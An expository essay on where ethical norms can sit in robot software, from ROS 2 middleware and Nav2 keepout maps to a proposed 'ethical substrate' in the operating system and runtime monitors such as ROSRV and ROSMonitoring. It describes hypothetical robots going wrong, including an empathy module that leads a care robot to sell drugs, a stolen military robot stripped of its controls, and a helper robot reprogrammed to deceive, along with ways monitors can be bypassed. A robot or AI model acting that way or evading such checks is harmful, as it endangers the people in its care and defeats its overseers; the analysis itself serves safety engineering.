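# Ethical constraints in robot operating systems: enforcing norms at run time or designing them into behaviour

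## The layers of a robot's software and where a norm can sit

Machine ethics is the study of how machines can behave ethically. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, distinguish it from the larger field that asks how the people who build, sell and use machines should behave. Suppose a care home wants its robot to stay out of residents' rooms unless they agree. Designers have two broad ways to put that rule into the robot's software. They can add a component that checks what the robot is about to do and blocks or replaces any action that breaks the rule, which engineers call runtime enforcement. Or they can make the rule a designed-in norm by building it into the robot's planning or training, so that the robot never tries to enter without permission.

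A norm is a rule that makes an action or a state obligatory (answering a call for help), forbidden (entering a room) or permitted (using the lift). Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with such rules, needs only one of these ideas to define the other two. If O(a) means "a is obligatory", then a is forbidden when not doing it is obligatory, so F(a) = O(not-a), and permitted when it is not forbidden, so P(a) = not-F(a). A robot cannot break a permission, but permissions matter because they lift prohibitions. For example, a resident's consent permits the robot to enter a room that was forbidden before. A robot that stands still in the corridor obeys every prohibition on entering rooms, but it may well be breaking an obligation, such as answering a call for help.

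### One command, from speech to motors

A nurse tells a care robot, "Take this water to room 12." The command passes through half a dozen layers of software before the wheels turn, and each layer handles it in a different form.

*Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2025 Team Description Paper* (Kobayashi, Isomoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a student team's home robot, which first uses the speech-recognition model Whisper to turn a spoken request into text. A large language model then receives the text, a description of the robot's role and a list of 12 skills, such as moving, grasping and finding an object. It picks one skill and its target at a time until the task is complete. This model is the task planner, and it works in words. The map it relies on also uses words. It stores each room as a labelled outline and each door with the room it leads to, so the software can work out which room a given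 point lies in.

The software then has to turn the words into a location. The home robot computes a point beside the outline of the named target. *From Language to Navigation Goals* (Martinez Fajardo, Pueyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that locates objects in the robot's view. It sends the request and a camera image to a vision-language model, which returns a box around the target, such as a mailbox. A depth camera measures the distance to the middle of the box, and the system uses geometry to convert the result into map coordinates. In four simulated trials with a bus stop as the target, the computed goal was on average 0.68 metres from the correct position. An error of that size hardly matters at a bus stop, but it could put a robot inside a bedroom when it should wait outside the door.

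From here on, the software no longer uses the phrase "room 12". Clearpath Robotics' *Nav2 ROS Actions* describes the goal sent to the navigation software as a pose (a position and a heading) and the name of a behaviour tree. A behaviour tree is a branching plan that fixes which step runs next and what happens if a step fails. In Nav2, a widely used navigation package, the behaviour-tree navigator receives the goal, runs the tree and calls smaller programs to do the work. Nav2's *Navigation Servers* describes the main ones. A path planner computes a route across the map, a controller turns the route into speeds for the base, and recovery behaviours respond to problems by backing up, spinning in place or, as a last resort, messaging a human operator.

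All of these are separate programs, and something has to carry messages among them. On a great many robots that something is ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, version 2. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Operating System 2*, call this part of it the plumbing. A program that does one job, such as reading the camera or planning a path, is a node. Nodes exchange data in three ways, which ROS 2's *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)* defines:

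- A topic is a named channel for continuous data. Some nodes publish to it, others subscribe, and a publisher needs no list of its subscribers.
- A service is a request with a reply, for short jobs such as asking for a robot's configuration.
- An action is for jobs that take a while. One node sends a goal, another sends back progress reports and finally a result, and the sender can cancel along the way.

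Driving to room 12 is an action in this sense. The term can be confusing because a ROS action is a pattern of messages, whereas the action a norm forbids is a deed. Macenski and colleagues point out that a developer can also watch any topic by adding a subscriber, without changing the rest of the system. A runtime monitor can observe the robot's messages in the same way.

The motor controller sits below the messages. Robots with ROS 2 often use a framework called ros2_control, whose central loop reads the hardware, updates every active controller and writes new commands, according to ros2_control's *Getting Started*. Limits at this level are only numbers, such as the minimum position of −1 and maximum of 1 that one sample robot description gives a joint. lbr-stack's *lbr_ros2_control* explains that the controllers and hardware drivers run inside a single process and communicate through shared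 memory. The final commands to the motors are therefore not ROS messages, and a check that reads only ROS messages will miss them.

The bottom layer is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which shares out processor time, memory and access to devices. By this point the nurse's request has become a stream of numbers that must arrive on time, so the motor loop needs the kernel to run it punctually. ros2_control's *Controller Manager* explains that the loop's main thread requests real-time scheduling with a priority of 50 on a scale from 0 to 99, and that the normal Linux kernel is poorly suited to hardware control because its developers tuned it for throughput.

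Some recent robots skip several of these steps. They use vision-language-action models, such as RT-2 and π0.5, which Martinez Fajardo and colleagues mention. These models are learned policies. A policy maps situations to actions, and here a neural network goes from camera images and an instruction more or less directly to movements. Such a robot still has motor drivers and a kernel underneath, but it may have no readable route or named skill between the instruction and the movements for anyone to inspect.

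### Why ROS 2 is not an operating system

The name Robot Operating System (ROS) has misled people from the start. In the abstract of *ROS*, Quigley, Gerkey and colleagues (2009) wrote that it is not an operating system "in the traditional sense of process management and scheduling" but a communications layer on top of ordinary operating systems. Sobol (2009), in *A look at Robot OS*, reported that the project called itself a "meta-operating system" because it offered services that programmers expect from an operating system, including hardware abstraction, message-passing and package management. ROS 2's *Basic Concepts* now uses the term middleware, meaning software between the computer's operating system and the robot's own programs.

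Kobayashi and colleagues' parts list separates their robot's host operating system, Ubuntu 22.04, from its middleware, ROS Noetic, which is a release of the first ROS. ROS 2 runs on Linux, Windows and macOS, and its messaging layer is replaceable. The May 2026 release of ROS 2, Lyrical Luth, works with several products built on the DDS messaging standard or with a different system called Zenoh. A proposal to put ethics "in the robot's operating system" could therefore mean changing the kernel or changing ROS, which are very different pieces of software with different information passing through them.

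### Five places for a norm

The kernel is the lowest layer where a norm could sit. It already enforces some rules. By default, for instance, an ordinary user on Linux needs an administrator's permission to claim the high priority intended for the motor loop. Every program on the computer depends on the kernel, so it appeals to anyone who wants a check that other software cannot bypass. The argument for an ethical substrate, a reasoning layer in the operating system that must approve every action, naturally leads there. But the kernel handles processes and bytes. A kernel-level rule about consent would need another program to identify bedrooms and determine whether anyone has consented.

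Middleware also has its own rules. Macenski and colleagues describe access-control policies in ROS 2 that fix which participants may communicate, and on which channels. A designer can use such a policy to allow only the navigation software to publish speed commands, which safeguards against a stray or malicious program. But the policy does not check the content of a command, so it cannot stop the navigation software from sending one that will carry the robot over someone's threshold.

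A designer can also add a separate layer above the middleware. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes one that sits between a language-model agent and the ROS 2 nodes. The agent requests a capability instead of commanding the robot directly, and the layer checks the request against a policy, watches the execution and can intervene. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) also keeps its ethical rules apart from the logic that runs the robot, so that people can change the rules, even for a single user, without rewriting the robot's behaviour. At this level a request can still have a name and a purpose. However, the layer governs only what passes through it, so a program that publishes speed commands directly bypasses it.

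A norm can also go into the planner. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) translates legal rules into constraints on a motion planner, using a logic in which one rule can override another. The paper's aim is for the law to act on robots *ex ante*, before they can carry out an illegal action, whereas it mostly acts on people afterwards. The last place is the learned policy, where training spreads the norm over the network's weights, so nobody can find a line of code that states it.

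Choosing among these five places involves a trade-off that is hard to avoid. A check low in the stack covers more of what reaches the motors but has less information. A check higher up can use information about words, rooms and people, but there is more software below it that can fail or bypass it.

### Stored, applied, reasoned about

Discussions of ethical robots tend to conflate three questions: where the software stores a norm, when it applies the norm, and whether the robot can reason about the norm.

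Nav2 illustrates the difference between the first two. Its tutorial *Navigating with Keepout Zones* shows how to forbid a robot part of a building. To specify the norm, someone opens a copy of the map in an image editor and paints the forbidden areas black, or uses shades of grey for places where the robot may go but preferably shouldn't. The navigation software reads the image into a costmap, a grid that rates how strongly the robot should avoid each patch of floor. It keeps two such grids. If the designer switches the keepout filter on only in the global grid, which the path planner uses, routes go around the black area. If the filter is on only in the local grid, which the controller uses while driving, the robot will not enter the area, but its planned path may still run straight through. The developers recommend using the filter in both grids in most cases.

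A single file in one place can act while the robot is choosing a route, which is close to a designed-in norm, or while it is already moving, which is closer to runtime enforcement. You therefore can't tell from the file's location which approach the designer picked.

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the philosopher James Moor, provides the usual vocabulary for the third question. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and an aircraft warning device that alerts pilots when they are near the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, decide what to do, and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor says it acts from ethics, not merely according to ethics. His other two kinds are anything whose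 actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch, and full agents such as normal adult humans, who have consciousness and free will. A robot that steers around a black patch on a map is an implicit agent, because it avoids the room but has no representation of why it should.

Winfield and colleagues call the distinction controversial, and one of their own examples shows why it is less clear than the definitions suggest. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz built a robot that declines an instruction if it reasons that obeying would harm the robot itself. Winfield and colleagues would rather call this robot implicit, because its designers only meant it to avoid bad outcomes for itself, yet they grant that its software reasons about obligation and permissibility. Their label is based on the purpose of the design, but for a question about software architecture it seems better to consider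 whether the program holds the norm in a form that it can weigh against another norm.

By that test, whether a robot reasons does not depend on which of the two broad designs it uses. A separate checker that caps the robot's speed at a fixed limit is runtime enforcement without reasoning. The planner in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* has its norms designed in, but it works from written rules that can override one another, which puts it much closer to Moor's explicit agent. Moor thought that aiming for merely implicit agents was settling for too little. Winfield and colleagues ask that all real-world robots be at least implicit agents. Neither position establishes how much reasoning a robot needs in an ordinary corridor.

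### The closed door

In an invented case that complicates that question, the care robot has carried the water to room 12 and found the door closed. Its rules forbid it to enter a closed room without the consent of the person inside. The nurse who sent it has gone to another floor, and the nurse's request does not count as the resident's consent. The robot's microphone then picks up a heavy thud from behind the door, followed by silence.

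It may be a fall, and the resident, who is 84 and frail, could be on the floor, unable to call out. It may also be a suitcase sliding off the bed while the resident is half dressed and has closed the door for that reason. The robot can speak through the door, alert the staff, or turn the handle with its arm.

To apply a norm, the software needs predicates, which are true-or-false statements that it computes from sensor data. "The door is closed" is easy enough to compute with a depth camera. "The resident has consented" is harder, because consent can be old, vague or given by a nod. The only evidence at this moment for "The resident has fallen" is one noise. Winfield and colleagues warn that accurate perception of risk and context is difficult even in controlled environments. In their example, a situation close to this one, a frail elderly person is at greater risk than a fit one, and a nurse's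 presence in the room changes the situation for a care robot.

The prohibition on entering certainly applies. Whether the robot also has an obligation to help, or to fetch someone who can, depends on what the designers wrote down or trained in. If they only blacked out room 12 on the map, the robot has a norm about floor space that doesn't account for consent or a thud.

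## The argument for putting ethics in the operating system

A rule painted on a map works only if the navigation software reads it. If the care home installs a different navigation package, the black patch over room 12 may stop working without anyone deciding that it should. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), who work on formal logic at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued that all ethical control above the operating system has this weakness and is "at best dangerously brittle". They want robots to reason about obligations with a theorem prover, at a level so low that no other program can avoid it.

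### Two stories and a requirement

Their main story takes place in 2084, when robots do most of the nursing. The company Illium Health finds that its robots' lack of empathy shortens the lives of dying patients, which costs it money. It buys an empathy module called COLT from a start-up. The executive in charge sees no ethical risk in COLT and approves it quickly. One of the upgraded robots looks after a historian with leukaemia. He has at most three months to live, and his six-year-old daughter will probably be homeless after he dies. Among his belongings the robot finds an old television drama in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT judges this to be right and instructs the robot to do the same.

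In the other story, unlike that one, somebody means harm. NATO has fitted all its military robots with excellent ethical controls, but they run above the operating system. A terrorist organisation steals one of the robots, removes the controls and keeps the rest.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord then describe two possible futures. In Future 1, the operating system has only shallow rules, such as one against firing a loaded gun aimed directly at a person. COLT's plan breaks none of them. In Future 2, the operating system contains a deep ethical reasoning system, the ethical substrate, which must approve every action the robot plans. This includes actions from modules added later, whose makers may have neither the expertise nor a business reason to think about ethics. They write that the thieves' easy modification is not possible in this future.

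They propose the Ethical Substrate Requirement to bring about Future 2. Under it, every robot operating system must include an ethical substrate between the sensors and actuators below and any higher-level cognitive system above, even if the higher system has its own ethical controls. Ideally, the substrate would also certify every change to the robot's modules. They were inspired partly by computer scientists who had recently proved the correctness of an operating-system kernel, seL4.

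The term "operating system" is less clear. Illium's robots run a fictional operating system that descends from UNIX, and a footnote compares it to ROS. If ROS counts, a check in the middleware could satisfy the requirement, and the kernel would not need to contain any ethics.

The two futures differ in both how deep the reasoning goes and how low in the software it sits, but these can be chosen separately. A designer could run a deep reasoner as an ordinary program and use the operating system only to stop other programs from bypassing it. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu kept the same two options eight years later in their contribution to *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the views of four researchers. Their four-step programme is to choose an ethical theory and a code, automate the reasoning, build it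 into the operating system, and install the result in a robot. For the third step, they again compare placing safeguards against "obviously" dangerous capabilities above the operating system with building a full substrate inside it. They hold that only the substrate guarantees that the chosen ethics stays in force when cybercriminals attack.

### What the substrate computes

To make the difference between the futures exact, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord attach four lists to every module M: the states M declares obligatory (OB), the states it treats as optional (OP), the states it declares forbidden (IM, for impermissible), and a knowledge base (KB) of what M can do and what it knows. The module's inner workings don't matter as long as it comes with these lists. The robot also has a knowledge base about the outside world, and in Future 2 it has its own lists of obligatory, optional and forbidden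 states.

The local check of Future 1 examines one module at a time:

KB(robot) ∪ KB(M) ∪ OB(M) ∪ OP(M) ∪ IM(M) ⊢ ⊥

Here ∪ pools the lists, ⊢ means that a proof exists, and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. If the pool leads to a contradiction, the module fails. The global check of Future 2 pools much more:

KB(robot) ∪ OB(robot) ∪ OP(robot) ∪ IM(robot) ∪ (all four lists of every module) ⊢ ⊥

If a contradiction turns up during a module's installation, the substrate can reject the module. It can also try to repair the pool with the smallest set of changes that restores consistency, and then apply those changes to the modules' code.

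The proofs use standard deontic logic, which adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists its distinctive principles:

- O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If a conditional is obligatory and its first half is obligatory, then so is its second half.
- O(p) → not-O(not-p). Two obligations never contradict each other.
- If p is a theorem, then O(p) is a theorem too. A theorem is a statement that follows from the logic alone, without any facts about the world.

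Govindarajulu and Bringsjord misstate the no-conflict principle in their prose. They write that if something is obligatory, its negation is optional, but their formula means only that the negation is *not obligatory*. By their definition, an optional state is neither obligatory nor forbidden, whereas the negation of an obligation is always forbidden. If the robot must answer a call for help, it may not ignore the call. The error does not affect their proof, which relies on the formula, but a programmer who coded the prose version would give the robot permission to neglect its duties.

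### The drug-selling example

They reduce the parable to a few lines to show that the global check catches what the local one misses. A robot has the empathy module COLT and the information-gathering module GEN.

| Line | Where it comes from | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | COLT | O(take care of the patient's needs) |
| 2 | GEN | The patient needs money |
| 3 | GEN | No other legal activity is open to the robot |
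| 4 | Robot's knowledge | Take care of needs, and the patient needs money → give money |
| 5 | Robot's knowledge | Give money → have money |
| 6 | Robot's knowledge | Have money → sell drugs, or some other legal activity |
| 7 | Robot's knowledge | Sell drugs → illegal act |
| 8 | Robot's designers | F(illegal act) |

The local check of COLT combines line 1 with lines 4 to 7. Line 4 applies only if the patient needs money, and that fact is in GEN's knowledge base, not COLT's, so the derivation stops there and COLT passes. The check of GEN combines lines 2 to 7. These include the fact about money but nothing that commits the robot to looking after the patient, so line 4 again does not apply and GEN passes too.

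Together, these lines are inconsistent if the robot does what COLT requires and takes care of the patient's needs. The patient needs money (line 2), so the robot gives money (line 4) and must therefore have some (line 5). It gets money either by selling drugs or by some legal activity (line 6). It has no legal way to get money (line 3), so it sells drugs, which is an illegal act (line 7) that its designers forbade (line 8). The theorem prover SNARK found the inconsistency automatically.

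The published premises weaken the demonstration by also listing "Take care of needs" as a plain fact in the robot's own knowledge. With that extra line, GEN's local check derives the illegal act without COLT, and GEN passes only because the check leaves out the designers' prohibition (line 8). Adding line 8 to every local check would fix that, so the example supports giving the robot some global prohibitions rather than checking modules jointly. Without the extra line, the example does support joint checking, because neither module fails alone even when the check includes line 8.

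### From a fact to an obligation

The proof has a larger gap. The derivation above concludes that the robot commits an illegal act, and a norm forbids illegal acts. These two statements are consistent in standard deontic logic. Forbidden things do happen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and a logic that ruled them out would be useless for talking about wrongdoing. A contradiction requires O(illegal act), which conflicts with O(not illegal act) under the no-conflict principle.

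So the obligation in line 1 has to carry through each step of the chain. The rule for this is that if p → q is a theorem, then O(p) → O(q) is a theorem. A causal link or a true conditional isn't enough, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe the rule as one for cases in which p "causes" q. Suppose the floor outside room 12 is wet today, so that if the robot delivers the water it will leave tracks. The robot ought to deliver the water, but it doesn't follow that it ought to leave tracks.

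Lines 2 to 7 are facts of this kind. The patient happens to be poor, and the robot happens to have no honest way of earning money. If the prover treats these facts as theorems, O(take care of needs) leads to O(give money) and so on down to O(illegal act), and the contradiction appears. But every theorem is obligatory in this logic, so it also follows that the patient *ought* to need money.

A simpler way to close the gap, without deontic logic, is to assume that the robot obeys all its norms, replace each "obligatory p" with p and each "forbidden p" with not-p, and look for a contradiction with the facts. If there is one, the robot can't obey all its norms in its present situation. This is probably the right test at installation, and it would explain why "take care of needs" appears as a fact. But it can't represent a robot that has already broken a norm, because it assumes that the robot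 obeys them all.

Neither version makes up for bad premises. In a footnote to the parable, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention that COLT could instead invent an equally addictive drug that the law doesn't yet cover. Line 7 would then be false, the contradiction would disappear, and the global check would let the robot sell the new drug. Line 3 is just as doubtful, since a real care robot could tell a social worker about the daughter. In her part of Nallur and colleagues, Louise Dennis argues more generally that engineers have to supply the ethical knowledge and can get it wrong even when the prover reasons correctly. Her example is a smart home that must turn on the lights for an evacuation at night. If its designers have listed the use of electricity as an intended harm, the system will leave the lights off even though its proof is correct.

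The automatic repair looks risky for a similar reason. The proposal measures a repair by the number of changes it makes. Deleting any one of the eight lines removes the contradiction, so deleting the prohibition on illegal acts counts the same as deleting COLT's obligation. Protecting the norms therefore requires a criterion other than the number of changes.

### After a norm is broken

Many useful norms cover what to do after something has gone wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls them contrary-to-duty obligations, and the puzzle about them goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1963. The encyclopedia works through the case of a broken promise and an apology. The care robot gives the same structure. Suppose that a positioning error has carried it across the threshold of room 12 without the resident's consent, and that its rules and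 situation are these:

1. The robot ought to stay out.
2. It ought to be that if the robot stays out, it does not report an intrusion.
3. If the robot does not stay out, it ought to report an intrusion.
4. The robot has not stayed out.

The list is reasonable, since any care home might adopt the rules and positioning errors happen, but it is inconsistent in standard deontic logic. Lines 1 and 2 together imply an obligation *not* to report, while lines 3 and 4 imply an obligation to report, and the no-conflict principle rules out having both.

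An installation check would not reveal the problem, because lines 1 to 3 are consistent until the robot crosses the threshold. From then on, every pool that contains the four lines is inconsistent, whatever the robot proposes to do next. Backing out and driving up to the bed both fail the check, so the substrate gives the robot no guidance when it needs some.

Dropping the no-conflict principle doesn't help much. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a single conflict in the remaining logic still makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. It also follows that the robot ought to both stay out and report an intrusion, which is a bizarre requirement. More promising repairs make obligations conditional from the start, so that "report" is obligatory *given* an intrusion. In one such system, by Carmo and Jones, a conditional obligation becomes an actual one only if the agent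 can still either fulfil or violate it. This would also block the conclusion that the patient ought to be poor, if the robot can do nothing about the patient's poverty.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord know about the paradox. They call standard deontic logic problematic, cite Chisholm in a footnote and use the logic only as a first approximation. Their own system has conditional obligations. The paradox is therefore a problem for their demonstration but doesn't undermine the requirement, although a working substrate needs a much richer logic than the one they use in the demonstration.

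### Three claims and an older idea

The Ethical Substrate Requirement combines three claims. The first, complete mediation, is that no action reaches the motors without passing the check. The second, permanence, is that nobody can remove the check. The third, joint checking, is that the substrate tests the modules together as well as individually. The parable of the historian is about joint checking and mediation, and the stolen robot is about permanence.

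Computer security has dealt with two of these since the 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's advice on how to do that when some users are malicious. The central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

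"Always invoked" corresponds to complete mediation, and "tamper-proof" corresponds to permanence. Joint checking has no counterpart, and it makes the condition of smallness harder to meet. A list of who may use which device is short, but a theorem prover with the knowledge of every module on the robot is large, and checking whether that knowledge is correct takes a lot of work.

Anderson also shows that an operating system is not inherently safe. In one of his examples, a Honeywell computer of the time, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf. The operating system could itself be treated as the checking mechanism, but with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

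The panel also left open which layer the mechanism should belong to. It could be part of a new operating system, or of a control program that runs beneath ordinary operating systems and gives each user a separate virtual machine. For a restricted task such as answering database queries, it could even be part of the application, as long as users had no other way into the computer and the software underneath was trustworthy.

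### Which claims need the operating system

Complete mediation requires a point that every motor command must pass through. ROS messages don't provide one on a robot with ros2_control, because the final motor commands bypass them. The kernel is a better place for the check, because the control software needs it to reach the motors, but at that level there are only numbers to check. A designer can divide the work by having the kernel let only one program use the motors and having that program accept only movements that belong to an approved action. The kernel then does ordinary access control, which it already supports, and the ethical reasoning runs where it has information about what is said, the rooms and the people. The designer still has to ensure that the numbers sent to the motors produce the action that the reasoner approved.

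Whether the check must be in the operating system to be permanent depends on who might want to remove it. COLT runs as an ordinary program, and file permissions can stop it from deleting anything important. A hospital technician with the administrator's password is harder to stop. Someone who has the robot on a workbench can install a different operating system or connect the motors to a different computer. Anderson states that the reference monitor assumes adequate physical security. The stolen robot violates that assumption, so moving the ethics down a layer or two makes the thieves' modification harder but not impossible. Hardware that runs only signed software at startup would slow them down further, but that is a different measure from an ethical substrate.

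Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare high-level ethics modules to the speed limiters in cars, which many drivers can disable by following online instructions without making the car any worse to drive. But a speed limiter is already a low-level, factory-installed device, so the comparison suggests that the level of a check matters less than whether the machine still works without it. A related proposal, *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, addresses this by treating ethics modules like device drivers. A robot that carries a gun, gives tax advice and drives on roads would need valid modules for gun law, the tax code and traffic rules, and it would lose the corresponding ability if it lacked the right module for its jurisdiction.

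Joint checking doesn't need the operating system, because it uses only the modules' lists and a computer that can run the prover. A package installer could do it, or the manufacturer's server could do it before anyone sends COLT to a robot. The drug-selling proof is a set of formulas that a prover can process on any machine.

### Lists that a module cannot supply

The joint check depends on accurate and complete lists. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that the lists may come with the module or that software may construct them automatically. They support this with general results in logic, which guarantee that every program has a logical theory that describes it. This is also true of a neural network, but the description would be a vast set of statements about weights and sums, none of them about taking care of needs.

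For a learned policy, the list would therefore come from the vendor. A vendor can state the policy's purpose but can't determine everything the policy will treat as worth doing in an untested situation. COLT's makers, for example, could sincerely have declared an obligation to take care of patients' needs, but would never have thought of listing the methamphetamine.

The pair's later writing moves away from learned modules instead of solving this problem. In Nallur and colleagues, they say that an ethical principle cannot be expressed in modern machine learning terms, and that automating ethics by learning alone is mathematically impossible. This looks too strong as a claim about what learned systems can produce, since large language models now state such principles and apply them to new cases. It is more persuasive as a claim about guarantees, because nobody can check a network's ethical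 reasoning the way one checks a proof. Dennis is more permissive in the same paper. She thinks some settings call for rigorous reasoning behind every decision, others need only a governor with clear rules, and learned ethics may be enough in a few.

Her co-author Vivek Nallur objects to the programme's starting point, the choice of an ethical theory. Several principles may apply to a real case, and he would let the preferences of the people affected help decide among them. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu concede that each of the main ethical theories contradicts the others and that they don't yet have a solution to recommend. Two carefully built modules from different vendors may therefore fail the joint check if they follow different theories.

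### Proofs against the clock

A robot also has to act on time. In propositional logic a prover always finishes, but the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of statements. In a logic with quantifiers, which can express "every patient" or "some room", a prover will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may search forever if there is none. The robot can proceed only once the prover has established that there is no contradiction, so the check may never finish for a harmless action.

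Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have a partial reply in the system that their laboratory was building at the time. It adds ethical reasoning to DIARC, a robot architecture from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University, in a stack of four layers:

1. The bottom layer does very fast, shallow reasoning. Its model is UIMA, the software framework behind IBM's quiz-playing system Watson.
2. If that layer finds that a situation deserves deliberate ethical reasoning, the next one looks for an analogous case in the past and considers the same decision.
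3. If the analogy gives no confident answer, a slower prover takes over. It uses a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus, with operators for knowledge, belief and obligation.
4. The top layer adds a richer kind of "if", which can express counterfactuals such as "if Jones had been more empathetic, Smith would have thrived".

Most situations would never get past the bottom layer, which saves a lot of time but sacrifices complete mediation. DIARC calls the stack only when it classifies a situation as ethically charged, so everything else goes ahead without ethical reasoning. "Take this water to room 12" sounds like a routine errand, and a quick, shallow judgement determines whether the robot reasons about consent at all.

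The stack's designers admit that it fails their own requirement that all plans, actions and changes to the software pass through the ethical layer. They consider the stack satisfactory for military use in the near term, until they get engineering control at the operating-system level. When they wrote, their laboratory had no such access to healthcare or military robots. The 2015 chapter therefore contains a requirement, a small proof and a prototype that doesn't meet the requirement, but no robot with an ethical substrate.

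A footnote in the chapter points to a better way to handle both speed and size. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, because a program only has to match each step against the permitted rules. A large, untrusted prover could search for a proof that an action is permissible, and a small, thoroughly verified checker could let the action through only if the proof is correct. That comes much closer to Anderson's third condition. The motors would also stay still whenever no proof arrived in time, which is the right default when the action is selling drugs. It is less obviously right outside room 12 after the thud, where standing still may break an obligation.

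### Whoever controls the rules

Even a substrate that nobody could remove would enforce harmful rules if it contained them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, argue that the abilities that make a robot ethical also make it useful for harm. To help people, a robot must predict the results of its actions and know what people want, and it can use the same knowledge to compete with them or deceive them. They programmed a small humanoid robot with an ethical layer to help a person in a game. A second robot played the person. By changing one line of code, they turned the helper first into a competitor and then into an aggressor that steered its partner towards losing.

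This affects permanence in a way that the story of the stolen robot leaves out. If the thieves can edit the list of forbidden states, they do not need to delete the substrate. Complete mediation would then subject every action the robot takes to a check that the thieves wrote. A manufacturer could make the same change before the robot leaves the factory.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical defence in which the robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the confirmation fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop determined designers or hackers. They conclude that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and needs governance backed by legislation, with responsibility resting on people, not robots. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* also relies on law to make its ethics modules compulsory, with a central authority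 to issue them. Such laws could bind a company like Illium Health, which operates openly and could lose its business, but they would have much less effect on the people who stole the NATO robot.

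## How a monitor intercepts a robot's actions in ROS

A year before Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called for a check that every action must pass, Huang, Erdogan and colleagues (2014) built something similar for a narrower purpose. Their paper, *ROSRV*, uses the LandShark, an unmanned vehicle that carries a paintball gun. The LandShark's software did not prevent it from shooting itself or accelerating so hard that it tipped over. ROS also had no protection against intruders. Any node could publish on any topic, and a new node with the name of an existing one replaced it.

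ROS 1 has a central node, the Master, where all the other nodes register. A subscriber gets the publisher's address from the Master and then connects to the publisher directly. ROSRV puts a substitute called RVMaster at the address where nodes look for the Master, and hides the real Master behind a firewall. RVMaster can then give the subscriber a monitor's address instead of the publisher's, so that messages pass through the monitor without any change to the code of either node.

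The rule for the paintball gun takes about a dozen lines. One part of the monitor reads the tilt of the gun turret and sets a variable to true if the angle is above −0.45. Another part runs when a trigger message arrives, and drops the message if the variable is false. The variable starts as false, so the gun can't fire until the monitor has received a safe reading. RVMaster also checks each registration against a list of what each computer may do. In the sample policy, only the operator's control unit may publish on the trigger topic.

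### Making a gap and filling it

ROSRV ran only on a release of ROS whose support ended in 2014. Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *ROSMonitoring*, wanted a tool that would outlast individual releases, so they left the Master alone and changed the names of the channels instead. Their simplest example has a node called talker, which keeps publishing "hello" on the topic chatter, and a node called listener, which subscribes to it. Interception works as follows:

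1. The user writes a configuration file that lists the topics to intercept, the type of message on each, and the nodes to reroute. For each topic, the user chooses "log", which only records messages, or "filter", which can also block them.
2. A generator reads the file and adds a line to the talker's start-up instructions, so that it publishes on chatter_mon instead of chatter. The listener still subscribes to chatter and now receives nothing.
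3. The generator also writes the monitor, an ordinary ROS node that subscribes to chatter_mon and publishes on chatter. It is a proxy, meaning that it stands between the two nodes and passes messages on.
4. When a message arrives, the monitor translates it into JSON, a common text format for structured data, and sends it to the oracle.
5. The oracle evaluates the property and returns a verdict.
6. If the message complies, the monitor publishes it on chatter. If not, the monitor records it and drops it, and can publish a warning that names the violated property.

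The oracle is a separate program, so users can write properties in any formal language that has an oracle. Ferrando and colleagues tried the filter on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity. Their property capped the speed setting at 10 for turns and 15 for driving straight. They had found these limits by testing which settings made the rover roll over. The monitor dropped any command above the cap.

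*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) extends the tool to services and to topics whose messages must stay in order. Order matters because the oracle checks messages as a sequence. If a resident agrees to let the robot in and the robot then requests entry, but the oracle receives the request first, it will reject an entry that the resident has allowed.

### NASA's route from English to code

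ROSMonitoring requires someone to write the formal property, which is easy to get wrong, so NASA's tools start from English. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) shows how one written requirement for a drone becomes a working monitor. The requirement is that if a motor draws more than a set current for 10 seconds while the wind is above a set speed, the current must return to the limit within another 10 seconds. Otherwise the battery may run down before the drone reaches its destination.

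The user enters this requirement in FRET, an editor that accepts a restricted form of English with separate fields for parts such as the condition, timing and response. FRET translates it into temporal logic, a logic for statements about when things happen. Ogma translates this into a program in Copilot, a language for writing monitors, and the Copilot compiler produces C code that always finishes in a predictable time. Ogma also generates a ROS 2 node to hold this code. The node subscribes to the current and wind readings, repeats the check whenever a new reading arrives, and publishes an empty message if the drone violates the requirement.

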